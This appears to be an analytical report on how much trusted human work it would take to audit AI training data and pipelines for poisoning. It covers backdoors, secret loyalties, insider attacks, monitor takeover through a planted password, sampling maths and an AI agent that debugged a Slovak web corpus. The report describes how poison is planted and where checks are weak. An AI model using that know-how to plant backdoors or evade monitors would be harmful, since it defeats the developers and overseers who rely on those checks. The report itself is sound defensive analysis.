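# How much trusted human work it would take to check AI training data and pipelines for tampering

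## What a full check would cover, and why it needs trusted people

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights using trillions of words of text until the model predicts that text well. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further on smaller sets of examples. The finished model's behavior depends on all of this text and on the software that processes it, so someone who can alter either can alter the model. Tampering is any secret or unauthorized change to training data, code, tools or weights. A full check for tampering would have to account for everything that went into the weights, which is difficult because it would take many hours of work from skilled people whose findings others can trust.

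Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that the damage from poisoned training data ends up in a model's learned behaviour, so there is no harmful line of code for a reviewer to find, as there may be in ordinary software. One common aim of poisoning is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. A more ambitious aim is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts a loyalty as secret only if operators, auditors and users do not know about it, which excludes a bias that the developer openly documents.

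Backdoors have already appeared outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone and without breaking into any system, put malicious text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

### From web crawl to deployed weights

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of their development.

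The largest input is 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Any outsider who can publish a web page can publish a poisoned document, a text placed so that a model trained on it learns behaviour its developer did not intend. However, the outsider can't be sure that the page will remain in the dataset after processing. Rules about length, language, symbols and spam phrases cut the pool to 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cuts it to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sort the remaining documents by topic and quality, and the final mix repeats the best-scoring web text up to seven times.

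These choices are all sensible, but an attacker could exploit some of them. The pipeline keeps the page with the latest crawl date among near-identical copies, so a slightly altered copy of a well-known page could replace the original. A poisoned page that scores well on quality could be included in the mix several times. An insider could more easily let poisoned pages through by changing a threshold or the examples used to train the quality classifier, without editing any documents. Other AI models are also used at this stage. The Olmo team used Google's Gemma 3 to identify which files in its collection of academic PDFs contained personal information, so a fault in Gemma could have changed Olmo's training data.

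The resulting mix contains 3.87 billion documents, or 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At an assumed ten seconds per document, one pass would take close to 6,000 person-years of 1,800 working hours each.

Pretraining the larger Olmo model and running the two shorter stages that follow took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference to compare them against, as Banerjee and Aarne note. Somebody with access to the cluster could slip in an extra batch of data, or load a doctored checkpoint when a run restarts after a crash. One way to check for this is a training replay, in which an examiner reruns part of the training from a saved checkpoint to see whether the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights.

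The second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens, more than half of which came from sources that the team labels synthetic. These sources include reasoning traces from other developers' models, such as Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. A compromised model that writes training text can pass its loyalties on to its successors, and Banerjee and Aarne expect a misaligned model to have ample opportunity to do this as companies hand more of their research to AI.

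The Olmo team fine-tuned the model last, training it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a test. Most fine-tuning data at commercial developers is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less strictly than web text. If the developer trains on user feedback, outsiders still have one way in. They can coax bad answers out of a deployed model and press the thumbs-up button.

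All of these stages run on software, much of it from third parties. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting programs on their way from source code to user, lists a real attack for nearly every step. In the SolarWinds case, the intruders compromised the build platform, the system that turns source code into a running program. The platform then added malicious behaviour to each build, so reviewers of the source code would have found nothing. A reproducible build would expose such a change, because anyone who repeats it from the same source should get a bit-for-bit identical program.

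AI developers are exposed to such attacks too. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier incident evidence*, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used code library, in May 2026. The attacker reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI reports no evidence in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that anyone altered its software.

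After training, an attacker can still replace the finished weights with a poisoned set from elsewhere, or insert a backdoor's trigger into the system prompt that every copy of the model receives. Replaced weights are the easiest change in the pipeline to catch, because finished weights don't change and a stored fingerprint of them stays valid.

### Provenance and content

A provenance check establishes where an item came from, who changed it and whether it is the item that was approved. A content check means reading or testing the item to judge whether it is harmful, wherever it came from. An item can pass one check and fail the other.

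Suppose a developer buys 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from a contractor. One of the contractor's staff has written forty of them so that the answer contains insecure code whenever the question mentions a certain company. On delivery, the developer computes a hash of each pair, a short fingerprint that changes if the pair changes. It then hashes these fingerprints together, two at a time, until a single value represents the whole set, and signs that value. Proving that a given pair belongs to the set then takes about ten hashes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a similar scheme for labelled audio data, in which changing even one label changes the final value and prevents training from starting. These checks detect any change made after delivery. The forty poisoned pairs were written before the first hash was computed, so they pass every check and the developer trains on them.

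Suppose the same delivery includes 300 worked sums with no record of who or what wrote them. A reviewer finds every one correct. If a copy of the developer's own model wrote them, and somebody had given that copy a hidden trait, training on them could still pass the trait on. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it works only when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share a base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects it in the data. With a record of which model wrote each sample, the developer would at least know which samples to distrust.

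The TanStack attack was similar to the forty poisoned pairs, but on a larger scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the malicious packages carried valid provenance certificates at Build Level 3, SLSA's highest current level for builds, because the attacker had used the library's own release process. The security company StepSecurity commented that such a certificate confirms which process made a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". Consistent with this limit, SLSA explicitly excludes both code quality and producers who mean harm from its scope.

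This distinction matters for the labour estimate because computers can compare hashes at almost no cost, but judging content is harder to automate. Banerjee and Aarne use a calculation to show why automatic filters fall short. They start from a finding that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, can be enough to backdoor a model. If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to submit a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus. The calculation also favours the filter, because it assumes that the filter discards no good text and that the attacker has not learned to evade it.

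### Why skill is not enough

The people who build training pipelines are the best placed both to recognize tampering and to carry it out. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. A skilled reviewer will report a clean result if they planted the backdoor themselves, or if they found it and have reason to keep quiet. A trusted reviewer therefore needs the skill to recognize tampering and enough vetting and independence that others can rely on the report, and the vetting takes additional time.

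An AI auditor, meaning an AI system that looks for tampering in data, code or another model, can also be compromised. If it learned from the same corpus as the model it is checking, the same poisoned documents may have trained it to ignore the trigger. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more direct attack, in which an insider who has planted a password that switches off a model's safeguards could use it to take over the monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack.

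Anthropic's experience shows why a clean result can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, includes a plan to examine a representative sample of the data and rewards used in fine-tuning. The aim was to find egregious conflicts with its published principles for its model Claude, "in ways that Claude itself can detect". In October 2026 Anthropic reported that the process had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and that it no longer runs the process routinely. A later re-run flagged nothing either. These results are fair evidence against crude faults in the sampled data. They are much weaker evidence against faults Claude can't see, and the process did not specifically target deliberate tampering.

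Every check has a trusted base, which is the set of people, programs and machines that must be sound for the check to mean anything. For the contractor's 1,000 pairs, it includes whoever approved them on delivery, the hashing program, the computer it ran on and the holder of the signing key. One can shrink this base but not eliminate it. SLSA calls trusted computing bases "unavoidable" and says hardening and verifying them is difficult, expensive and manual. It recommends trusting a few platforms and automating the rest. An engineer examines each build platform in depth once, then a program can verify the signature on every item the platform produces. The skilled hours therefore grow with the number of platforms rather than the number of items.

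Hardware can take over part of the task through attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about which software it is running, but the hardware's maker must then be trusted too. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a similar method for training itself. A verifier has to trust only a small program that signs the record and some hashing steps that take little compute, rather than the entire training run. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify that program, so human examiners would have to spend their time checking that this is true.

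### Forethought's Plans A, B and C

In a rough Forethought note published for discussion on 7 January 2026, Tom Davidson asks what machine-learning research could prevent catastrophic data poisoning. The answer depends on how well companies secure their systems, so he distinguishes three levels of security. Under Plan C, a company only audits the finished model, by testing its behaviour and examining its internals. Plan B adds a reliable way to stop anyone from replacing a widely deployed model or its standing instructions. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data, which the company can filter before training or search afterwards if an audit finds something odd.

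Davidson suspected, without giving evidence, that the leading companies were then at Plan C. If he was right, an attacker would probably have found it easier to fine-tune a disloyal model separately and substitute it for the real one than to poison the training data. He regards Plan B as a stopgap that will not be reliable in the end. But he thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems capable enough to make it catastrophic could also speed up the engineering that a tamper-proof record requires.

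That argument is plausible for engineering hours, though Davidson gives no figures. He expects Plan B to be the likelier outcome if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, which would leave less time to build anything. He also lists a misaligned AI system as a possible attacker, alongside outsiders and insiders. If such a system writes the software that records the training data, someone outside its influence has to check that part of the trusted base, and the checking takes no less work even if the code was easy to produce.

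At least one company has made progress towards these plans since January. Anthropic's roadmap of October 2026 describes a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights, which is a step towards Plan B. The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of manipulation by insiders, attackers or AI models. These records would bring it nearer to Plan A, although the published goal does not commit the company to making them tamper-proof or covering every training document.

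### Which defences keep needing people

Banerjee and Aarne list infrastructure defences that are in effect the components of Plan A. They don't estimate how many hours each would take, but the way each one works suggests where the labour would be needed.

| Defence | What software or hardware can do | Human work that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage and duplicate copies | Block overwriting and compare the copies | Little after set-up, mainly control of access |
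| Repeated hashing of stored data and deployed weights | Run on a schedule | Investigating any mismatch |
| Transformation logs | Record each filter and edit | Reading the log and judging whether a change had a good reason |
| Provenance metadata | Store web address, date and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it | Tracing data from contractors and other suppliers |
| Multi-party approval | Hold a change until enough people have signed | A second competent person for every change to data, filters or deployed models |
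| Separate teams for separate filters | Enforce limits on access | Extra staff and coordination |
| Planted samples that the filters ought to catch | Insert them and count the misses | Writing new samples as attacks change |

Storage and hashing are close to a one-time effort. Approval probably takes the most work, because it recurs with every change and a signature is worth little unless the second person understands what they are signing. Changes are also frequent. Ettinger and colleagues describe data sources that were under constant revision throughout Olmo 3's development, with five major rounds of tests for the midtraining mix alone.

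Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures slow developers down enough to discourage their use. They add in a footnote that separating the filter teams lowers productivity and means that only a few researchers know the whole filtering process. Those researchers would need the closest vetting, and any check on their work would have to come from people who do not already know the system.

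## Reading a pretraining corpus: hand audits and the Slovak FineWeb2 study

The estimate of 6,000 person-years for Olmo 3's pretraining mix is based on ten seconds per document. That is long enough to notice spam, but an ordinary reader needs almost five minutes to read the average document in the mix, which has about 1,150 words. The work of reading a corpus properly depends on its word count and people's reading speed.

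*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. By the usual rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds about 11.25 trillion words. Reading it once at that speed would take 47 billion minutes, or 788 million hours, which is about 440,000 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. Each further trillion tokens adds about 29,000 person-years.

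Fifteen trillion tokens was a realistic size for a pretraining corpus two years ago. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at 14.8 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describe corpora of about that size. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report larger ones, as does NVIDIA on a model card from August. When the AI company MiniMax released its M3 model in June, it wrote that it could now scale its training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens.

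| Corpus | Tokens | Person-years for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | 173,000 |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | 365,000 |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 17 trillion | 496,000 |
| NVIDIA model card | More than 20 trillion | More than 584,000 |
| Microsoft AI, main pretraining run | 30 trillion | 875,000 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger model | 33 trillion | 963,000 |
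| MiniMax | About 100 trillion | 2.9 million |

The last row is a rough upper estimate, because MiniMax's data includes images and other media and the calculation treats every token as text.

### How far the assumptions move the estimate

Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same text can give quite different token counts. The 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers that its developers compared. The text takes just as long to read either way, so 440,000 person-years is probably a better estimate for that corpus than the 365,000 in the table. The estimates also depend on reading speed. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so reading 15 trillion tokens would take between 347,000 and 595,000 person-years.

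The kind of text matters more. Code makes up 54.6% of Microsoft AI's pretraining mix, and a reviewer checking code for something hidden will read it more slowly than a magazine article. If code took only twice as long as prose, the total for that corpus would rise from 875,000 person-years to 1.35 million. Adding a second independent reader, in case the first is involved in the tampering, would double any of these figures.

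Microsoft AI trained on its mathematical text more than five times and on its code about 2.2 times, but used only around half of its available web text. Reading each passage once and skipping text the model never saw would reduce the work to at most 16.9 trillion tokens, or about 490,000 person-years. Reviewers could do this only if they had a trustworthy log of which documents entered training.

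Developers could also share the work. About 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3* comes from data that NVIDIA has released publicly. If trusted reviewers had already read that data and published hashes of what they read, Motif's developers could compare hashes instead of reading the data again, saving roughly 255,000 person-years. However, a poisoned document that the reviewers missed would reach everyone who builds on the release.

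Even under the most favourable of these assumptions, reading a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take more than a hundred thousand people a full year. People have read samples instead.

### What people have read by hand

The best-documented hand audit is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), for which 51 volunteers from the language-technology community checked 205 corpora, each covering one language in one of five public datasets. They marked up to 100 random lines from each corpus as correct, in the wrong language, mistranslated or not language at all. They read about 21,000 of some 18 billion lines, or between 0.00004% and 0.002% of the sentences in each dataset.

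A native speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 well-formed English sentences, while a volunteer working in an unfamiliar language could spend two hours on "detective work" with dictionaries and web searches. The whole audit therefore took between seven and 420 hours, which is less than a quarter of a person-year even at the upper end. It found that less than half of the text was usable in 87 of the 205 corpora, and that 15 contained no correct sentences. In one dataset, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi.

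Faults like these are easy to find because they affect a large share of the lines. They had gone unreported mostly because few developers could read the languages they were in. When Kreutzer and colleagues weighted their results by the size of each language, about 93% of the sentences in that same dataset were fine. An attacker might well pick a small language because few developers can read it, so a full check would need trusted reviewers in every language of the corpus. Volunteers who didn't speak a language could partly stand in for those who did. On one dataset, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. But it takes much less skill to recognize that a line is not Javanese than to recognize that a fluent Javanese paragraph was written to mislead a model.

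Software was a poor substitute for hand audits in this case. Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the noisiest corpora with a stronger automatic language identifier, which raised the median share of correct sentences from 13.8% to 43.9%. But the filter also removed most of the correct sentences, a 77.5% loss in recall.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English corpus of 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens from one crawl of the web, mostly using automated counts. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so their English text was probably machine-translated. The researchers also found nearly 34 million tokens from US military websites, and test questions from benchmarks that developers use to score models.

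In one of their few readings by hand, Dodge and colleagues examined text that had been removed from C4. The corpus's makers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 of the dropped documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. If an insider has tampered with a filter, part of the evidence is in the text it removed. A reviewer who wants to examine that text has much more to search, because C4 held 1.4 trillion tokens before cleaning, nine times as many as it kept.

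Five years later, people still read only selected parts of a pretraining corpus. Staff at Microsoft AI explore and label documents by hand to find failure modes, check the filters' precision and audit the most influential source categories. They also label examples used to teach classifiers and AI judges to sort the rest.

### The Slovak FineWeb2 study

FineWeb2 is a public collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, all processed with one recipe. Its makers could not test every language, so they asked users to review the text in their own languages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, October 2026) describes an attempt to have an AI agent do this review for Slovak. The Slovak portion has 26.5 million documents from 351,844 websites, and the average document has 438 words. One person would need about 450 years to read it all at Brysbaert's rate.

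The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, read very little of the corpus. It could open at most 300 documents, but it could query the metadata without limit, including web addresses, crawl dates, duplicate counts, counts of swear words and the confidence scores of language-identification software. Its instructions did not name any type of defect to look for. For every defect it reported, it had to write a selector, a database query that picks out the affected documents, and measure what share of the corpus the query matched.

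Three runs cost $2.21, $2.84 and $2.45, and the agent opened fewer than 200 documents in each. Together they produced seven distinct findings. A native Slovak speaker then labelled documents from each finding, mixed with other documents, without seeing where any of them came from. A document counted as defective if it was junk, mixed Slovak with Czech or was in another language.

| What the agent reported | Share of corpus | Labelled documents judged defective |
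|---|---|---|
| Machine-made pages on Google's free Firebase hosting | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam made of jumbled keywords | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Machine-translated articles on "slo." addresses | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Network of adult "doorway" pages | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Text mixing Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech text labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |

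The speaker judged two of 25 randomly drawn comparison documents defective. The labels therefore supported six of the seven findings. These six cover three separate problems, because the three kinds of adult spam overlap and so do the two Czech findings.

The Firebase pages were by far the largest problem. About 1.4 million documents on 2,851 addresses held incoherent text stitched together from scraped fragments, much of it about money. They were almost absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023. The pipeline's filters let them through because they were identified as Slovak with high confidence and no two were close copies. Even with much stricter settings on the same signals, 86.6% would have passed. Whoever ran these pages was probably after search traffic. But 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor, and they got over 5,000 times that many into a widely used training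 corpus without breaking into anything.

The speaker's labels contradicted the finding that may be most interesting for a search for tampering. According to the agent, hundreds of unrelated and seemingly hijacked domains were serving the same Russian health articles, machine-translated into fluent Slovak. The speaker saw only the text, not the web addresses, and judged just one of fourteen documents defective. That verdict is reasonable for a study of quality, because the text was readable. However, a poisoning campaign could look much the same, with fluent text from a suspicious source. Hiding the web addresses protected the labels from bias but also removed the provenance that made these 73,835 documents stand out.

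### A cheaper way to choose what to read

Šuppa and colleagues also tested whether the agent's freedom to explore was worth paying for. They used each of four fixed rules to pick 300 documents, then showed the same model the first 400 characters of each document, without any tools. The most productive rule picked the documents whose language label had the lowest confidence score. It led to four selectors that the labels supported, for $1.03, while no agent run produced more than three. Together, the four rules yielded six supported selectors covering four problems for $4.46, compared with six covering three problems for $7.50 from the three agent runs.

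The agent supplied an exact count over the whole corpus for each of its selectors, whereas the researchers had to measure the fixed rules themselves. It also offered an explanation of why the pipeline had missed the documents, which the fixed rules did not. Once written, the agent's seven selectors check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because they use metadata that earlier software had already computed. When Šuppa and colleagues tried them on 28,720 documents that the agent had never touched, each selector matched nearly the same share as before.

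Low confidence scores are useful for finding text in the wrong language, and swear-word counts are useful for finding adult spam, but a poisoned document in clean English may not stand out on either measure. The fixed rules did well here because the defects were ordinary and showed up in the metadata, and the agent's selectors did well largely for the same reason.

### The human work that remained

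Šuppa and colleagues drew 358 documents for labelling, and one native speaker labelled 255 of them. If those 255 were of average length and the speaker read them in full, the study cut the human reading from 450 person-years to about eight hours.

The study's results depended heavily on this small amount of work. The speaker labelled in two passes, and the definition of junk became clearer between them, but the speaker kept 117 of the earlier labels without judging them again. An AI model then tabulated the evidence and proposed 24 verdicts, which the speaker adopted without considering each one separately. The tabulation had left out seven labels, and when the researchers restored them, the best fixed rule went from tying with the agent to clearly beating it. Such a slip does little harm in a study of web spam, but in a search for tampering, the trusted base would include both the model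 that proposes the verdicts and the script that counts the labels.

The labels also measure only how often a selector is right about the documents it picks, so nobody knows how many defective documents it misses. A further run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, cost $8.17 and reported four kinds of defect that the other runs had not, including 903,273 machine-translated documents on the Slovak-language pages of foreign websites. No one has checked these four kinds by hand. If the largest is real, three runs of the cheaper model missed defects in 3.4% of the corpus.

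The search did not cover deliberate concealment. The agent's instructions were to look for patterns that recur across documents, websites or crawls, with the note that "a single strange document is not a finding". That is sensible for cleaning a corpus, but an auditor who followed it would ignore the kind of oddity that a careful attacker might leave. 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.001% of the Slovak text, so an agent that opens fewer than 200 documents is very unlikely to find one by chance.

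### The price of one AI pass

An AI model could read the whole corpus instead. Šuppa and colleagues gave documents to Claude Sonnet 5 in batches of twenty and measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents. At that rate, one pass over the Slovak corpus would cost $90,456. It would cost $12,309 at token prices alone, without the overhead of the software they used to run the model.

The Slovak corpus holds about 11.6 billion words, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds about 970 times as many words. At the same cost per word, one pass over the larger corpus would cost between $12 million and $88 million, and one pass over 100 trillion tokens would cost between $80 million and $585 million. For each later model, a developer that trusted the earlier pass could use stored hashes of the documents to send only new or altered ones to the AI reader.

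These prices cover only the first 400 characters of each document, roughly a seventh of an average Slovak one. An attacker who knew this would put the harmful passage further down. Reading whole documents would cost less than seven times as much, because the instructions and the model's answers would not get longer with the text, so the cost would be at most about $600 million for 15 trillion tokens. If documents were as long as those in the Olmo 3 mix, there would be fewer of them and the 400-character pass would cost only $5 million to $34 million, but the AI would also see a smaller fraction of the text.

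For a fair comparison, people should also read only the first 400 characters. That would take them around 60,000 person-years, so the AI pass costs roughly $200 to $1,400 for each person-year it replaces. Any trusted reviewer would have to be paid more than that, so on price alone the AI pass is the clear choice if the AI reader is itself sound.

People still have to read whatever the AI flags. Suppose it wrongly flags one document in a thousand. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 26 billion documents if they were as long as the Slovak ones, so people would have 26 million false alarms to read, which would take about 440 person-years. The total depends heavily on what the AI is asked to flag. In the random Slovak sample, the native speaker judged two documents in 25 defective, and an AI that flagged ordinary junk at that rate would leave people with about 35,000 person-years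 of reading. To keep the human share small, the question must be narrow enough to let ordinary spam through but broad enough to catch a poisoned document whose form nobody knows in advance.

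## Searching for 250 poisoned documents by sampling

Trusted reviewers who can't read a whole corpus could read a random sample of it. The required sample size depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker has to plant. The figure of 250 comes from an experiment that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025.

### Where the number comes from

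In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

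The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. The backdoor was very simple, making the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured its effect by comparing the text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is) with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

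In this experiment, 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They also got similar results in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack on Meta's Llama 3.1.

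The team tried three numbers of poisoned documents, and 250 was the smallest that worked, so the true threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to plant, and a secret loyalty might take far more documents.

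A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this second stage of training. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

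Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare-string trigger. The model they used for this comparison issued the command on 20% of prompts when trained with about 500,000 poisoned documents, and on 1.4% with 2,500. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with about 50,000 poisoned documents gave only 0.8%, so the low figures are noisy. Still, a reliable backdoor of this kind seems to need far more than 250 documents at this model size. The attack grew stronger as models got larger, so commercial models may need fewer poisoned documents. Because every corpus in the study was the same size, we can't tell from the results whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters.

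### The sampling rule

Let k be the number of poisoned documents, f the share of the corpus that reviewers read, and d the probability that a reviewer recognizes a poisoned document on reading it. If reviewers choose documents at random, they catch any given poisoned document with probability fd. It escapes with probability 1 − fd, and all k of them escape with probability (1 − fd)^k. The chance of at least one catch is therefore:

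1 − (1 − fd)^k

For a 95% chance of catching at least one of k = 250 poisoned documents, fd must be about 0.012. Reviewers who recognize every poisoned document they read must read about 1.2% of the corpus, and those who recognize one in ten must read about 12%. The share they must read is roughly 3/(kd). Reviewers who recognize only one in a hundred have a 92% chance of catching one even if they read the whole corpus.

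Reading all of a corpus of 100 billion documents would take about 4.5 million person-years, if its documents are as long as those in the Olmo 3 mix and people read at the average speed for non-fiction. The table shows how much of that reading is needed for a 95% chance.

| Poisoned documents | Reviewers recognize | Share to read | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | All | 1.2% | 53,000 |
| 250 | One in ten | 12% | 530,000 |
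| 2,500 | All | 0.12% | 5,400 |
| 2,500 | One in ten | 1.2% | 54,000 |
| 500,000 | All | 0.0006% | 27 |
| 500,000 | One in ten | 0.006% | 270 |

Skimming at ten seconds a document would cut the first figure to about 1,800 person-years, but few reviewers would recognize well-written poisoned documents at that speed.

Each poisoned document has a 1.2% chance of landing in a 1.2% sample, however many clean documents surround it, so the size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. A larger corpus does take more labour to check, because 1.2% of it is more text. The same check would take about 2,100 person-years for the Olmo 3 mix and 53,000 for 100 billion documents, while the attacker plants 250 documents in either case.

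If attackers instead needed to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, the labour would not grow with the size of the corpus. With one document in a thousand poisoned, reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document after reading about 3,000 random documents, which would take one person about 240 hours.

Some attacks do depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that, in an attack on fine-tuning data, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 out of 10,000. Poison would make up about 40% of a random sample from either dataset, though reviewers may not recognize it. The damage from poison that only makes a model worse in general also seems to depend on the percentage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of quality on clean text as a power of the poisoned share.

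The formula assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent, but an attacker may well use one disguise for all 250 documents. If reviewers see through one disguise in ten, they will miss nine such attacks in ten even if they read the entire corpus. A clean sample means that if the corpus held 250 poisoned documents of a kind reviewers can recognize, the sample would have missed them one time in twenty. This doesn't make the corpus 95% likely to be clean.

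### Why election audits can use small samples

Election officials can check millions of votes with a small sample because an error that changes the outcome has to be large. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. *Doing More With Less* (Stark, 2025) describes a version that tests whether the total number of errors exceeds the minimum that would make the outcome wrong.

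Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. The winner of its Senate race led by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points (Radcliffe 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Moving one ballot from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so the machines would have had to misread at least 595,000 ballots, or about 6% of them, for the reported winner to be wrong. If they had, a random sample of 50 ballots would include at least one misread ballot 95% of the time. A real audit would normally examine more ballots, to allow for harmless discrepancies.

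The total number of ballots hardly affects the sample size an election audit needs. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that when auditors compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each, the sample they need is inversely proportional to the percentage margin, so halving the margin doubles the sample. For 250 poisoned documents in 100 billion, the equivalent of the margin is a few billionths.

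Georgia has completed several such audits. After its primary runoff in June 2026, officials across all 159 counties hand-counted 401 batches of ballots from two races. The results matched the machine count more than 99.99% of the time, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). An error rate of 0.01% is harmless in most elections, but in a corpus of 100 billion documents it would allow 10 million poisoned ones, 40,000 times as many as the attacker needs.

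Examining only a fraction of the data would be a serious weakness in a training-data audit modeled on the Texas election audit. Some critics of the Texas audit demanded a full hand count for the same reason, but their objection is weak for a race with a 12-point margin. Texas officials can also order a full recount if the sample leaves them in doubt, whereas no developer could have people read the whole corpus.

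Two parts of the procedure would still be useful to a developer. Texas officials chose which ballots to check by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public, so nobody could know the selection in advance. A developer should likewise freeze the corpus before drawing the sample, or an insider could put the poison where reviewers won't look. Auditors also need an authoritative count of all the ballots. A signed list of document hashes could serve the same purpose for a corpus and prevent an insider from leaving documents out of the draw.

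### Finding one document and removing the rest

Reviewers who read 1.2% of a corpus and recognize all the poison in it will find three of the 250 documents on average. If they delete those three, the model will still train on the other 247. To leave only 100 poisoned documents, the level at which the gibberish attack failed, they would have to read about 60% of the corpus, which would take 2.7 million person-years. If the attacker had planted 500 documents, the same amount of reading would still leave about 200.

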